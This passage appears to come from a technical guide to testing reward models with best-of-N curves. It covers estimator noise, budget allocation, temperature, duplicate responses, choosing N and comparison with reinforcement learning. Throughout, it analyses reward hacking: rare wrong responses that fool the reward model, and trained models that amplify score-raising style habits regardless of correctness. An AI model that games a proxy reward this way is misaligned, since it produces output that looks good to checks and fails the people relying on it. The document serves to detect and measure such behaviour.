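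The benchmark's choice of prompts may hide rarer responses that fool the reward model. It leaves out prompts with 32 right answers out of 32, since no reward model could pick a better response, and most prompts with more than 90% right. Suppose a generator solves a problem 99.8% of the time and the remaining responses fool the reward model. There is a 94% chance that all 32 responses would be right and the benchmark would drop the problem, but best-of-512 would get it wrong 64% of the time.

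The table lists the largest N in these and some other papers, and the chance that a sample of that size includes at least one response of a kind that occurs 0.2% of the time.

| Paper | Largest N | Chance of including the rare response |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 8 | 1.6% |
| Frick and colleagues | 32 | 6% |
| Li and colleagues | 64 | 12% |
| Jia and colleagues | 64 | 12% |
| Yu and colleagues | 512 | 64% |
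| Huang and colleagues | 8,192 | over 99.9% |
| Aouad and colleagues | 8,192 | over 99.9% |

These papers are too few to represent the field, but among them, the ones with the largest N were written to study overoptimization or selection itself. A new reward model can look good at N = 8 or 64 without having been tested at the values of N where those papers found problems.

### How one response can bend the curve

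At N = M, the only possible subset is the whole pool, so each problem contributes a single pick that is either right or wrong. Points at smaller N average over many subsets, but when N is close to M, the reward model picks the same response from most of those subsets, so these points are less reliable than they look.

Suppose a pool holds eight responses. Ranked from lowest to highest score, the first seven are wrong, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right and right. The table shows the curve when the eighth response is right and when it is wrong.

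| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top response right | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top response wrong | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

One response determines whether the curve rises steadily or rises and then collapses completely. Both curves are smooth because the top response has weight N/M, which grows gradually with N.

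Averaging over problems reduces the effect of each response but leaves the same pattern. Suppose there are 200 problems, and on four of them the top response happens to be wrong when another pool would probably have had a correct one at the top. This lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points at N = M, 1 point at N = M/2 and half a point at N = M/4. On a logarithmic axis, the curve declines more steeply towards the end, as one might expect from reward hacking.

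The weights also give the size of this noise. Let $r = N/M$. When N is more than about ten, the top response has weight $r$, the next about $r(1-r)$, the next about $r(1-r)^2$, and so on. The squares of these weights add up to $r/(2-r)$. If the highest-scoring responses are all equally likely to be right, independently of each other, the estimate for one problem is as precise as the average of

$$\frac{2-r}{r} = \frac{2M}{N} - 1$$

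fresh runs of best-of-N. The same weights give the correlation between the sampling error at N and the error at the last point, which is $\sqrt{r(2-r)}$.

| N | M | M/2 | M/4 | M/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of fresh runs | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Correlation with the error at N = M | 1 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Three or four points that decline together at the end of a curve are therefore not separate pieces of evidence, because they may all depend on the same few responses.

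### Variance between and within problems

For problem $i$, write the estimate as $\hat A_i = A_i + e_i$, where $A_i$ is the true best-of-N accuracy on that problem and $e_i$ is the error from sampling a finite pool. The pool formula is unbiased, so $e_i$ averages zero on every problem and is uncorrelated with $A_i$. The variances therefore add. With $n$ independently chosen problems, the variance of average accuracy is

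$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A) = \frac{1}{n}\left[B + \frac{W}{2M/N-1}\right].$$

Here $B$ is the variance of $A_i$ across problems, and $W$ is the average of $A_i(1-A_i)$, which is the variance of a single best-of-N pick within a problem. If overall accuracy is $p$, then $B + W = p(1-p)$. The two terms in brackets correspond to data noise and prediction noise.

Wang prefers to estimate the two components separately, since their total depends on how many answers the tester sampled. Separate estimates also help in planning a best-of-N test, because a tester who has $B$ and $W$ from a pilot can predict the standard error for any number of problems and any pool size.

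In Miller's example, where the number of questions is fixed at 198, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 points because of an arithmetic slip, which puts the variance of the difference between questions at 1/9 instead of 1/12. The same slip raises Miller's estimate of the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference from 727 to 969.

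### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a tester can generate 128,000 responses and expects accuracy of about 80%, with $B$ = 0.10 and $W$ = 0.06 at every N of interest. The table gives the standard error of accuracy, in percentage points, for three ways to divide the responses.

| Allocation | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 problems, 64 responses each | 0.7 | 0.9 | no estimate |
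| 250 problems, 512 responses each | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 125 problems, 1,024 responses each | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The first allocation is best for estimating best-of-16 accuracy, with about a quarter of the last allocation's standard error for the same number of responses. But it cannot estimate accuracy at N = 512, however many problems the tester adds.

At N = 512, the second allocation does slightly better than the third, even though each problem contributes only one pick. In general, a pool is most efficient for a fixed budget when the number of equivalent runs, $2M/N-1$, equals $\sqrt{W/B}$. M can't be smaller than N, so M = N is best whenever $W$ is no larger than $B$, as it is here.

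The best pool for measuring a fall is usually somewhat larger, because pairing reduces $B$. If $B$ for the difference is 0.02 and $W$ is still 0.06, the best M is about 1.4 times N.

A mixed design can serve both purposes. The tester might sample 64 responses to each of 1,000 problems, then extend the pools for 65 of those problems to 1,024 responses each, for about 126,000 responses in total. The standard error would be about 1 point at N = 16. At N = 512 it would be over 4 points, so the test could detect a collapse but not a modest fall. The tester must choose the 65 problems at random, because choosing those where the reward model already looked bad would exaggerate the fall.

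### Why twice the largest N

The *WebGPT* appendix that gives the pool formula requires only that M be at least the largest N. Setting M equal to the largest N may be the most efficient choice when problems are plentiful and the budget is tight. But many testers use a benchmark with a fixed number of problems, so they can reduce the noise only by using a larger pool.

Suppose there are 500 problems and the tester wants to measure the fall from N = 16 to N = 512, with $B$ = 0.02 and $W$ = 0.06 as before. If we ignore the much smaller sampling error at N = 16, the standard error is 1.3 points with M = 512, 0.9 with M = 1,024 and 0.8 with M = 2,048. With 500 problems, it can't fall below 0.6 however many responses are sampled. Going from N to 2N responses per problem removes most of the avoidable noise, and doubling again removes only a little more.

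A pool of 2N responses also lets the tester see how much the result depends on chance. Splitting each pool randomly in half gives two curves up to N that differ only because of sampling. With a pool of only N, the two curves would stop at N/2.

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a related check in a study of individual benchmark questions. It shuffles the 20 stored responses for each model and question 100 times and repeats its analysis with the first 5, 10 and 15. On all six benchmarks, larger subsets gave results closer to those from the full 20. Some of this agreement is automatic, since a subset of 15 contains three quarters of the full set. Comparing two separate halves of the responses avoids this overlap.

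### Temperature

The sampling temperature controls how often a generator picks less likely tokens, and it can matter as much as pool size. At temperature $T$, the generator raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a response gets too high a reward only if the generator samples a rare token at one point, where the only alternative is a common token. If the rare token has a probability of 0.2% at temperature 1, its probability at temperature 0.7 is 0.014%. The chance that a pool of 1,024 responses contains such a response then drops from 87% to 13%, about the same as for a pool of 70 at temperature 1.

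Some samplers also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 95%, it would keep only the usual token in this example, so no pool, however large, would contain the response that fools the reward model.

Real responses involve hundreds of such choices, so the effect of temperature on a whole curve is hard to predict. Raising the temperature to explore more of the tail also changes the generator, which may then produce incoherent text that users would never see. The reward model's mistakes on that text would have little practical importance. The tester should sample with the same temperature and any top-p limit that people will use in practice.

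Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a less noisy curve. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right on each question is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 it always gives the more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the noise within questions but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Best-of-N would also be pointless at temperature 0, since all N responses would normally be identical.

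Sampling more responses does not remove the effect of temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random variation, which averages out over more questions or repeated runs, from the effect of a fixed choice such as the temperature or the model. It recommends either averaging over several such choices or reporting how much the result changes between them. For best-of-N, separate curves at two or three temperatures are more useful than an average, which could hide a fall that occurs at only one temperature.

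### Duplicate responses

If a generator produces the same response several times, the copies should stay in the pool, because removing them would make rare responses look more common than they are.

Duplicates limit what a large N can test. Suppose the highest-scoring response to a problem makes up 5% of the generator's output. Best-of-64 already returns it 96% of the time, so the curve is nearly flat from there on. A tester who continues to N = 1,024 will see no fall, but the extra responses will have given the reward model almost nothing new to score. Heavy duplication is most likely with short answers, low temperatures, or generators trained too long on a small set of problems.

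The number of distinct texts in each pool is therefore worth reporting alongside M. For long solutions, it should be close to M. Differently worded solutions can repeat the same reasoning, so the number of distinct final answers is also useful.

If sampling at temperature 1 produces many exact copies of long solutions, the code probably has a bug. For instance, a program that resets its random number generator to the same seed for every batch could produce eight copies of the same 128 responses. The pool would appear to hold 1,024 responses, but the last point on the curve would be best-of-128.

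### Reporting that no fall was seen

A claim that a reward model "does not overoptimize" needs a range and a margin of error. Suppose accuracy on 500 problems is the same at N = 16 and N = 512, and the difference has a standard error of 0.9 points. The one-sided 95% limit is 1.645 standard errors, so a fall of up to 1.5 points would still be compatible with the data. The tester could report the result as follows:

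Measured accuracy did not change between N = 16 and N = 512, and a fall of more than 1.5 points is unlikely (one-sided 95% limit). We sampled 1,024 responses at temperature 1 for each of 500 problems and did not test N above 512.

The limit also gives a rough idea of how rare the responses that fool the reward model must be. If they always outscored right answers and were equally common on every problem, a loss of 1.5 points at N = 512 would correspond to about three such responses in 100,000. This assumes that accuracy was not rising for other reasons. If accuracy rose on some problems while it fell on others, the average could stay level even with many more of these responses.

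## Using the curve to compare reward models, choose N and predict training

Developers use best-of-N curves to decide which reward model to adopt, how many responses to sample and whether to train a language model against the scores. They often first reduce each curve to one number, which can hide whether accuracy was rising or falling.

### Reducing a curve to a score

Frick and colleagues compute three scores for each reward model in their benchmark, from curves that run from K = 1 to K = 32, where K is their symbol for N:

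- **Best point:** the highest accuracy at any K.
- **End score:** the accuracy at K = 32.
- **Loss:** the average squared error against the best response in the sample.

If $g$ is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{K=1}^{32}\mathbb{E}\big[(g(\text{pick}) - \max g)^2\big].$$

The squared difference is 1 when the sample contains a right answer that the reward model fails to pick, and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore the average gap between the oracle curve and the best-of-N curve. Reward models tested on the same pool share an oracle curve, so ranking them by loss gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy over all 32 values of K.

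The best point can never be lower than the generator's plain accuracy, because K = 1 is one of the candidates. This makes bad reward models look better than they are. For example, the benchmark includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which agreed with human voters on only 6% of the pairs where the voters preferred the shorter response. On answers from GPT-4o-mini, its best point is 0.554, close to the 0.578 of Starling-RM-7B-Alpha, a real reward model. Their end scores are further apart, at 0.425 for NaiveVerbosityModel and 0.516 for Starling.

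The peak-to-final drop is the highest score on the curve minus the final score. The table shows results for four reward models on answers from Claude 3 Haiku, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Reward model | Best point | End score | Drop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.633 | 0.605 | 0.028 | 0.131 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.565 | 0.462 | 0.103 | 0.253 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.565 | 0.485 | 0.080 | 0.232 |
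| Athene-RM-8B | 0.560 | 0.531 | 0.029 | 0.183 |

The last three reward models peak within half a point of each other, but Athene-RM-8B ends seven points above InternLM2-7B-Reward. A developer who can pick N freely might treat the three as equals, but one who plans a large search or can't measure where each curve peaks on the real task should prefer Athene-RM-8B.

### Averages over N

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a process reward model that estimates, at each step, the chance that a valid solution goes wrong and the chance that a faulty one recovers. The paper compares this model with other reward models by average accuracy over N = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. This average is less noisy than any single point, but it doesn't show whether accuracy rises or falls as N grows.

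Here are two invented reward models, with accuracy in percent:

| | N = 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 80 | 79 | 76 | 71 | 64 | 74.0 |
| Reward model B | 68 | 71 | 73 | 75 | 76 | 72.6 |

A has the higher average, although its accuracy falls at every step and ends 12 points below B's. A is the better choice for someone who will always sample eight responses, but anyone who used the average to judge quality at large N would choose the wrong model.

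The result also depends on the spacing of the N values being averaged. These five values give each doubling equal weight. Averaging over every whole number from 8 to 128 would put more than half the weight above N = 64. If accuracy changes linearly with log N between the five points, that average is about 71% for A and 74% for B, which reverses their order. Frick and colleagues' loss also weights every K equally, so half its weight comes from K = 17 to 32.

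In Gan and colleagues' comparison, a process reward model trained only on step labels clearly has a problem with one generator, a Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The generator gets 51.6% of problems right with a single response, but selection with this reward model averages 46.0% across five values of N. The reward model might do badly at every N, or it might help at N = 8 and collapse by N = 128. These problems have different remedies, and reporting all five accuracies would have shown which one occurred.

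### Comparing reward models fairly

To compare two reward models, the tester should have both score the same responses to the same problems, and should use the same program to mark the responses. The tester can then subtract one model's accuracy from the other's on each problem and calculate a paired standard error, as when comparing two values of N. Using a separate pool of responses for each model would only add sampling noise.

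A small lead between reward models should be compared with its standard error. Gan and colleagues' reward model averages 74.4% across six generators, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained, averages 74.1%. All the results come from the same 500 problems. If the two models disagreed on the outcome of 10% of problems, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points for one generator, and about 0.6 for the average of six even if the generators' results were independent. A lead of 0.3 points would then be too small to show that either model is better.

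How the step scores are combined may also have affected the ranking. Gan and colleagues use only the last step's score for each solution. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM did 1.5 points better with the product of all the step scores, a gain five times the lead in question. A fair comparison would use the rule that each reward model's developers recommend.

### Rankings change with the generator

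A reward model can be good at judging one language model's responses and poor at judging another's. Frick and colleagues tested 14 reward models on responses from four generators. These are the positions of five of them by end score:

| Reward model | Gemma-2-9b | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-8B | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
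| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 3 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 8 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 11 | 11 | 11 | 5 |

The rank correlation between the end scores on two generators ranges from 0.55, for Llama-3-8B and Claude 3 Haiku, to 0.88, for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B. Part of the disagreement is noise, because each generator has only about 640 prompts and each prompt contributes a single pick at K = 32. The prompts also differ between generators, because Frick and colleagues drew them separately for each generator and removed those that were too easy or too hard for that generator.

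Noise is unlikely to explain the largest changes, though. Nemotron's end score is 8 points higher than OffsetBias's on answers from Llama-3-8B but 11 points lower on answers from Claude 3 Haiku.

Gan and colleagues report an even larger reversal. The process reward model trained only on step labels beats one trained partly on its own confident predictions by 13.6 points on answers from Llama 3 70B, but loses to it by 13.9 points on answers from the DeepSeek-trained generator. Their own model has the highest overall average but ranks fifth of eight on Qwen3-1.7B. The same reward model also adds 17.6 points to the plain accuracy of Llama 3 70B but 4.1 to that of Qwen3-8B, which starts much higher.

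Changing the task can reorder the models just as much. InternLM2-7B-Reward ranks second of 14 on MATH by Frick and colleagues' best-of-K measure. It ranks 13th on MBPP-Plus, the set of short programs with extended tests, where it does slightly worse than the baseline that prefers long answers. OffsetBias ranks ninth on MATH and first on MBPP-Plus.

A published ranking is a good way to shortlist reward models, but the final choice should rest on best-of-N curves drawn with the generator and kind of problem that the reward model will be used on. A developer who plans to replace the generator later should keep the problems and the answer key, so that redrawing the curve takes only new responses and scores.

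### Choosing N with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues designed HedgeTune to find the N at which true reward peaks. For ordinary best-of-N it works as follows.

1. Collect responses that have both a proxy reward and a true reward.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its quantile $u$, the share of responses that score lower.
3. Treat N as a continuous quantity and estimate the slope of mean true reward,

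$$A'(N) = \int_0^1 a(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du,$$

where $a(u)$ is the true reward at quantile $u$. With real data, the integral becomes a sum over the collected responses.

4. Find the N at which the slope is zero, using a standard numerical method such as bisection.
5. Round to the nearest whole number.

The factor $1 + N\ln u$ is positive when $u$ is above $e^{-1/N}$ and negative below it. At N = 11 the boundary is 0.913, so increasing N slightly moves probability from the lower 91.3% of responses to the top 8.7%. HedgeTune chooses the N at which this shift stops raising true reward.

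Khalaf and colleagues check the method on an example with a known answer, in which true reward is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$. The best responses are then at quantile 0.923, and anything scored higher is worse. The mean true reward of the pick is proportional to

$$\frac{N}{(N+12)(N+13)},$$

which peaks at $N = \sqrt{156}$, or about 12.5, so N = 12 and N = 13 are equally good. If the best possible response has a reward of 1, the mean rises from 0.19 at N = 1 to 0.68 at the peak and is back down to 0.32 at N = 80. HedgeTune finds the peak correctly.

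A tester who already has a pool of marked responses can read the highest point off the curve, since the pool formula gives accuracy at every N. HedgeTune is more useful for methods with a continuous setting, such as soft best-of-N, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its score. The choice is nearly random when $\lambda$ is small and nearly the same as best-of-N when it is large. Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 responses and found that soft best-of-N with a tuned $\lambda$ improved expected reward by 10% over ordinary best-of-N, starting at about N = 50. They also report that simple estimates can make the calculation numerically unstable for soft best-of-N.

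Reward model scores are not comparable between prompts, which is why Khalaf and colleagues used a single prompt in that experiment. With many problems, the tester should compute quantiles within each problem and then average the slopes. The average curve may have several turning points, and the slope is zero at troughs as well as peaks, so the tester should find every point where the slope changes from positive to negative and compare these peaks.

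If the peak is flat, a smaller N can give nearly the same accuracy with less sampling. In the earlier example with 0.2% top-ranked errors, accuracy is 97% at N = 8 and 97.5% at N = 11. Choosing N = 8 saves about a quarter of the sampling and limits the damage if the errors are more common than expected. The highest measured accuracy is partly luck, so the tester should choose N on one set of problems and report accuracy on another.

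### Why the best N may not transfer

HedgeTune and the curve both require true rewards, which a developer doesn't have when the reward model is in use. Khalaf and colleagues call this step a one-time calibration and suggest getting the true rewards from a language model acting as a judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every response. If either makes the same mistakes as the reward model in use, the measured peak will be at too large an N.

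The other danger is that the calibration problems differ from the real ones. The table compares the earlier example of top-ranked errors (first row) with two other invented tasks. If a share $p$ of responses are right and a share $q$ are top-ranked errors, accuracy is $(1-q)^N - (1-p-q)^N$.

| Right responses | Top-ranked errors | Best N | Accuracy at N = 6 | N = 11 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
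| 40% | 0.2% | 11 | 94% | 97% | 88% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 64 | 26% | 42% | 85% |
| 40% | 2% | 6 | 85% | 80% | 27% |

Right answers are rarer on the second task, so N has to be larger. A developer who tuned N on the first task and used the resulting N = 11 on the second would lose half the available accuracy. On the third task, the responses the reward model scores highest are wrong more often. Tuning on the second task and using the resulting N = 64 on the third would reduce accuracy to 27%, which is worse than sampling a single response.

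Real reward models also differ in whether they have a good N. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger model. They flipped 25% of the labels in some settings and used four random seeds for each setting. Some of these proxies had a clear peak. Others disagreed with the true reward throughout, so the best choice was to ignore them. An N tuned for one training run of a reward model may therefore be wrong for the next.

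A practical rule is to calibrate separately for each generator and each broad type of problem. Where no answer key exists, people can compare the responses picked at a few values of N on a sample of real prompts, which takes far fewer judgements than marking the whole pool. Yu and colleagues' caution penalty and Huang and colleagues' selection rule are alternatives to lowering N. Both aim to make a large N safer, but each has a setting to tune.

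### How selection compares with reinforcement learning

Many developers care about best-of-N mainly as a way to preview training with little compute. Before they update a language model's weights with the reward model's scores, they want to use the curve to check for signs of reward hacking.

There is a theoretical reason to expect that it might. Training usually maximises the mean proxy reward minus a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\lambda r}$ and rescales. Khalaf and colleagues compare this solution with a variant of best-of-N that draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of candidates and returns the highest-scoring one. When scores are uniformly distributed and both methods have the same mean score, their KL divergences from the original model differ by at most 0.007 nats.

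When the mean scores are equal, that difference is also the KL divergence between the two distributions, so by a standard inequality their accuracies can differ by at most about 6 percentage points. Training that reached the exact optimum would therefore behave much like best-of-N selection.

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-N with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in a simulated setup. PPO used far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, and its gold reward began to fall at a higher KL divergence. Best-of-N searches close to the original model, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model that earlier steps have changed. Without a KL penalty, the divergence therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

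The gold reward also follows a different formula. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, they fitted

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, in place of $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-N. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At $k$ times that distance, the share of the peak gain that remains is $k(1-\ln k)$, while for best-of-N it is $1-(k-1)^2$.

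| Distance, relative to the peak | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 100% | 75% | 0% | −195% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 89% | 61% | 0% |

Past the peak, the decline is gentler under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N, at least on this scale. The formula for reinforcement learning fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite, and its coefficients differ from those for best-of-N. So a developer can't use the KL divergence at which a best-of-N curve peaks to decide when to stop training. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise. A change to the model that is unrelated to reward still increases the KL divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while increasing it only slightly.

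The curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning look much more alike when the horizontal axis shows the proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning needs a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, but it then peaks at a higher gold score.

Developers can use the mean proxy score at the N where true reward peaks as a warning level during training on similar prompts. Once the mean proxy score in training passes that level, further increases may no longer mean better responses, so developers should check true reward more often. Stopping training immediately could miss some improvement, since true reward may still be rising.

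Even this rule depends on how training is set up. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but no higher gold score. This widened the gap between the two, and the same proxy score corresponded to less real improvement. The warning level may also be quite different outside their simulated setup.

### Do better curves lead to better training?

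Several groups have trained models with different reward models and compared the results with earlier tests. The evidence is mixed.

Wen and colleagues measured policy regret, the true reward lost by optimizing a proxy instead of the true reward. In their tests, pair accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than it predicted reinforcement learning results. Similarly, *RewardBench 2* scores track best-of-N performance closely, but a high-scoring reward model could still train a policy badly when the two came from different base models. Kim and colleagues found that the pair tests that best predicted overoptimization did not always best predict downstream performance, and they recommend using overoptimization as a tool for designing benchmarks rather than as the final goal.

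Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. Their test was the most realistic because ordinary users judged the results.

1. The original model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored them. Its top-scoring response became the preferred example, and another response, chosen at random by rank, became the rejected one.
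3. They trained one copy on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without further sampling.
4. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies and three unmodified models.

The curve was only a moderate predictor of arena score, even though the preferred examples in step 2 are best-of-16 picks. Across the nine reward models, average best-of-K performance had a correlation of 0.59 with arena score, calculated from the published averages. InternLM2-20B-Reward ranked second by best-of-K, but the copy trained with it scored 1173, just below the untrained model's 1178. InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked sixth, but the copy trained with it was third-best, at 1204.

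Frick and colleagues found that simpler measures, such as accuracy on pairs, tracked the arena results better than the three curve scores. They suggest that the curve scores matter less for DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses, and may be more useful for methods more prone to overoptimization. But with only nine models, the ranking of the measures is uncertain. For the area under the ROC curve, one of the measures they prefer, the same calculation gives 0.63, barely above 0.59.

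The outcome was also a poor match for the test, because the curves measure correct answers in mathematics, programming, science and similar tasks, while the votes measure what people like in a conversation. The arena scores are also close together. The best copy's 38-point lead over the untrained model corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons, and the four lowest copies are within four points of each other, with margins of error of about nine or ten points.

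In their human preference tests, a reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted training results better than its average score did. They think this is because a language model in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. By the same reasoning, a developer comparing reward models should draw a separate curve for each type of problem and pay most attention to the worst one.

Newer evidence from Gan and colleagues appears to favour the curve. They trained Qwen3-4B on 8,000 mathematics problems with each of seven process reward models and tested it on six benchmarks. Ranking the reward models by average best-of-N accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by Qwen3-4B's accuracy after training, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The two best reward models for selection were also the two best for training. However, the comparison covers only seven reward models, and almost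 two thirds of the best one's lead over the second-best comes from AIME, which has very few problems.

Their tests of different versions of their own model are less encouraging:

| Version | Best-of-N average | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| Trained without labels for individual steps | 74.2 | 61.6 |
| Trained without labels for final answers | 72.0 | 59.8 |

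Removing the step labels lowers the score by only 0.2 points in selection but by 3.8 in training. Similarly, when Gan and colleagues added more training data with final-answer labels, best-of-N accuracy barely changed, while accuracy after reinforcement learning rose from about 63.2% to 65.8%.

The likely reason is that Gan and colleagues use only the last step's score for best-of-N but every step's score during reinforcement learning. A reward model without step labels can be good at judging finished solutions but bad at locating mistakes, and a best-of-N curve based on the last step won't show this weakness.

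They also used the reward model only when all eight sampled responses to a problem were wrong, so it had to tell better wrong responses from worse ones. A best-of-N test can't measure this, because every pick from a set of wrong answers is wrong. When training uses a reward model this way, a test of how well it locates the first error is more relevant than the curve.

Even when selection and training use the same score, a best-of-N curve depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size. A reward model that ranks responses perfectly would therefore have an excellent curve, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that it can train a language model extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the language model tends to produce.

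### Responses that selection never finds

Best-of-N only changes how often the generator's existing responses appear, and it can make a response at most N times more common. At N = 512, a response that occurs once in a million samples is therefore selected at most about once in 2,000 problems. The curve will look clean even if the reward model gives that response a very high score and it is completely wrong.

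Reinforcement learning can produce responses that are too rare to appear in a best-of-N pool, because it can make them common in stages. Suppose three habits of style each appear independently in 1% of responses, and each raises the score regardless of correctness. One response in a million has all three. A pool of 512 has only a 0.05% chance of containing such a response, and a 14% chance of containing one with at least two of the habits. Training can reinforce each habit separately. Once each appears in 90% of responses, 73% of responses have all three, a combination that the best-of-N test was unlikely to include.

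Increasing N extends the search only slowly. N = 60,000 reaches only 10 nats of KL divergence, and 30 nats would take about 29 trillion samples per problem. KL divergence is an imperfect scale for comparing best-of-N with training, but the calculation gives an idea of how much further a trained model could move than best-of-N with any practical N.

A best-of-N curve that rises throughout is weak evidence that training against the same reward model will be safe. An early fall is more informative because it shows that the reward model scores some wrong answers above correct ones, and that the original language model already produces those wrong answers. Training would start by making them more likely.

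Developers can also redraw the curve during training by saving the language model at intervals, sampling a new pool from each saved version and scoring it with the same reward model. Responses that were one in a million at the start may become common enough to appear in a pool of 1,024. The value at N = 1 shows whether training has improved the language model's own accuracy, and the rest of the curve shows whether the reward model can still distinguish correct from incorrect responses in the new pool.
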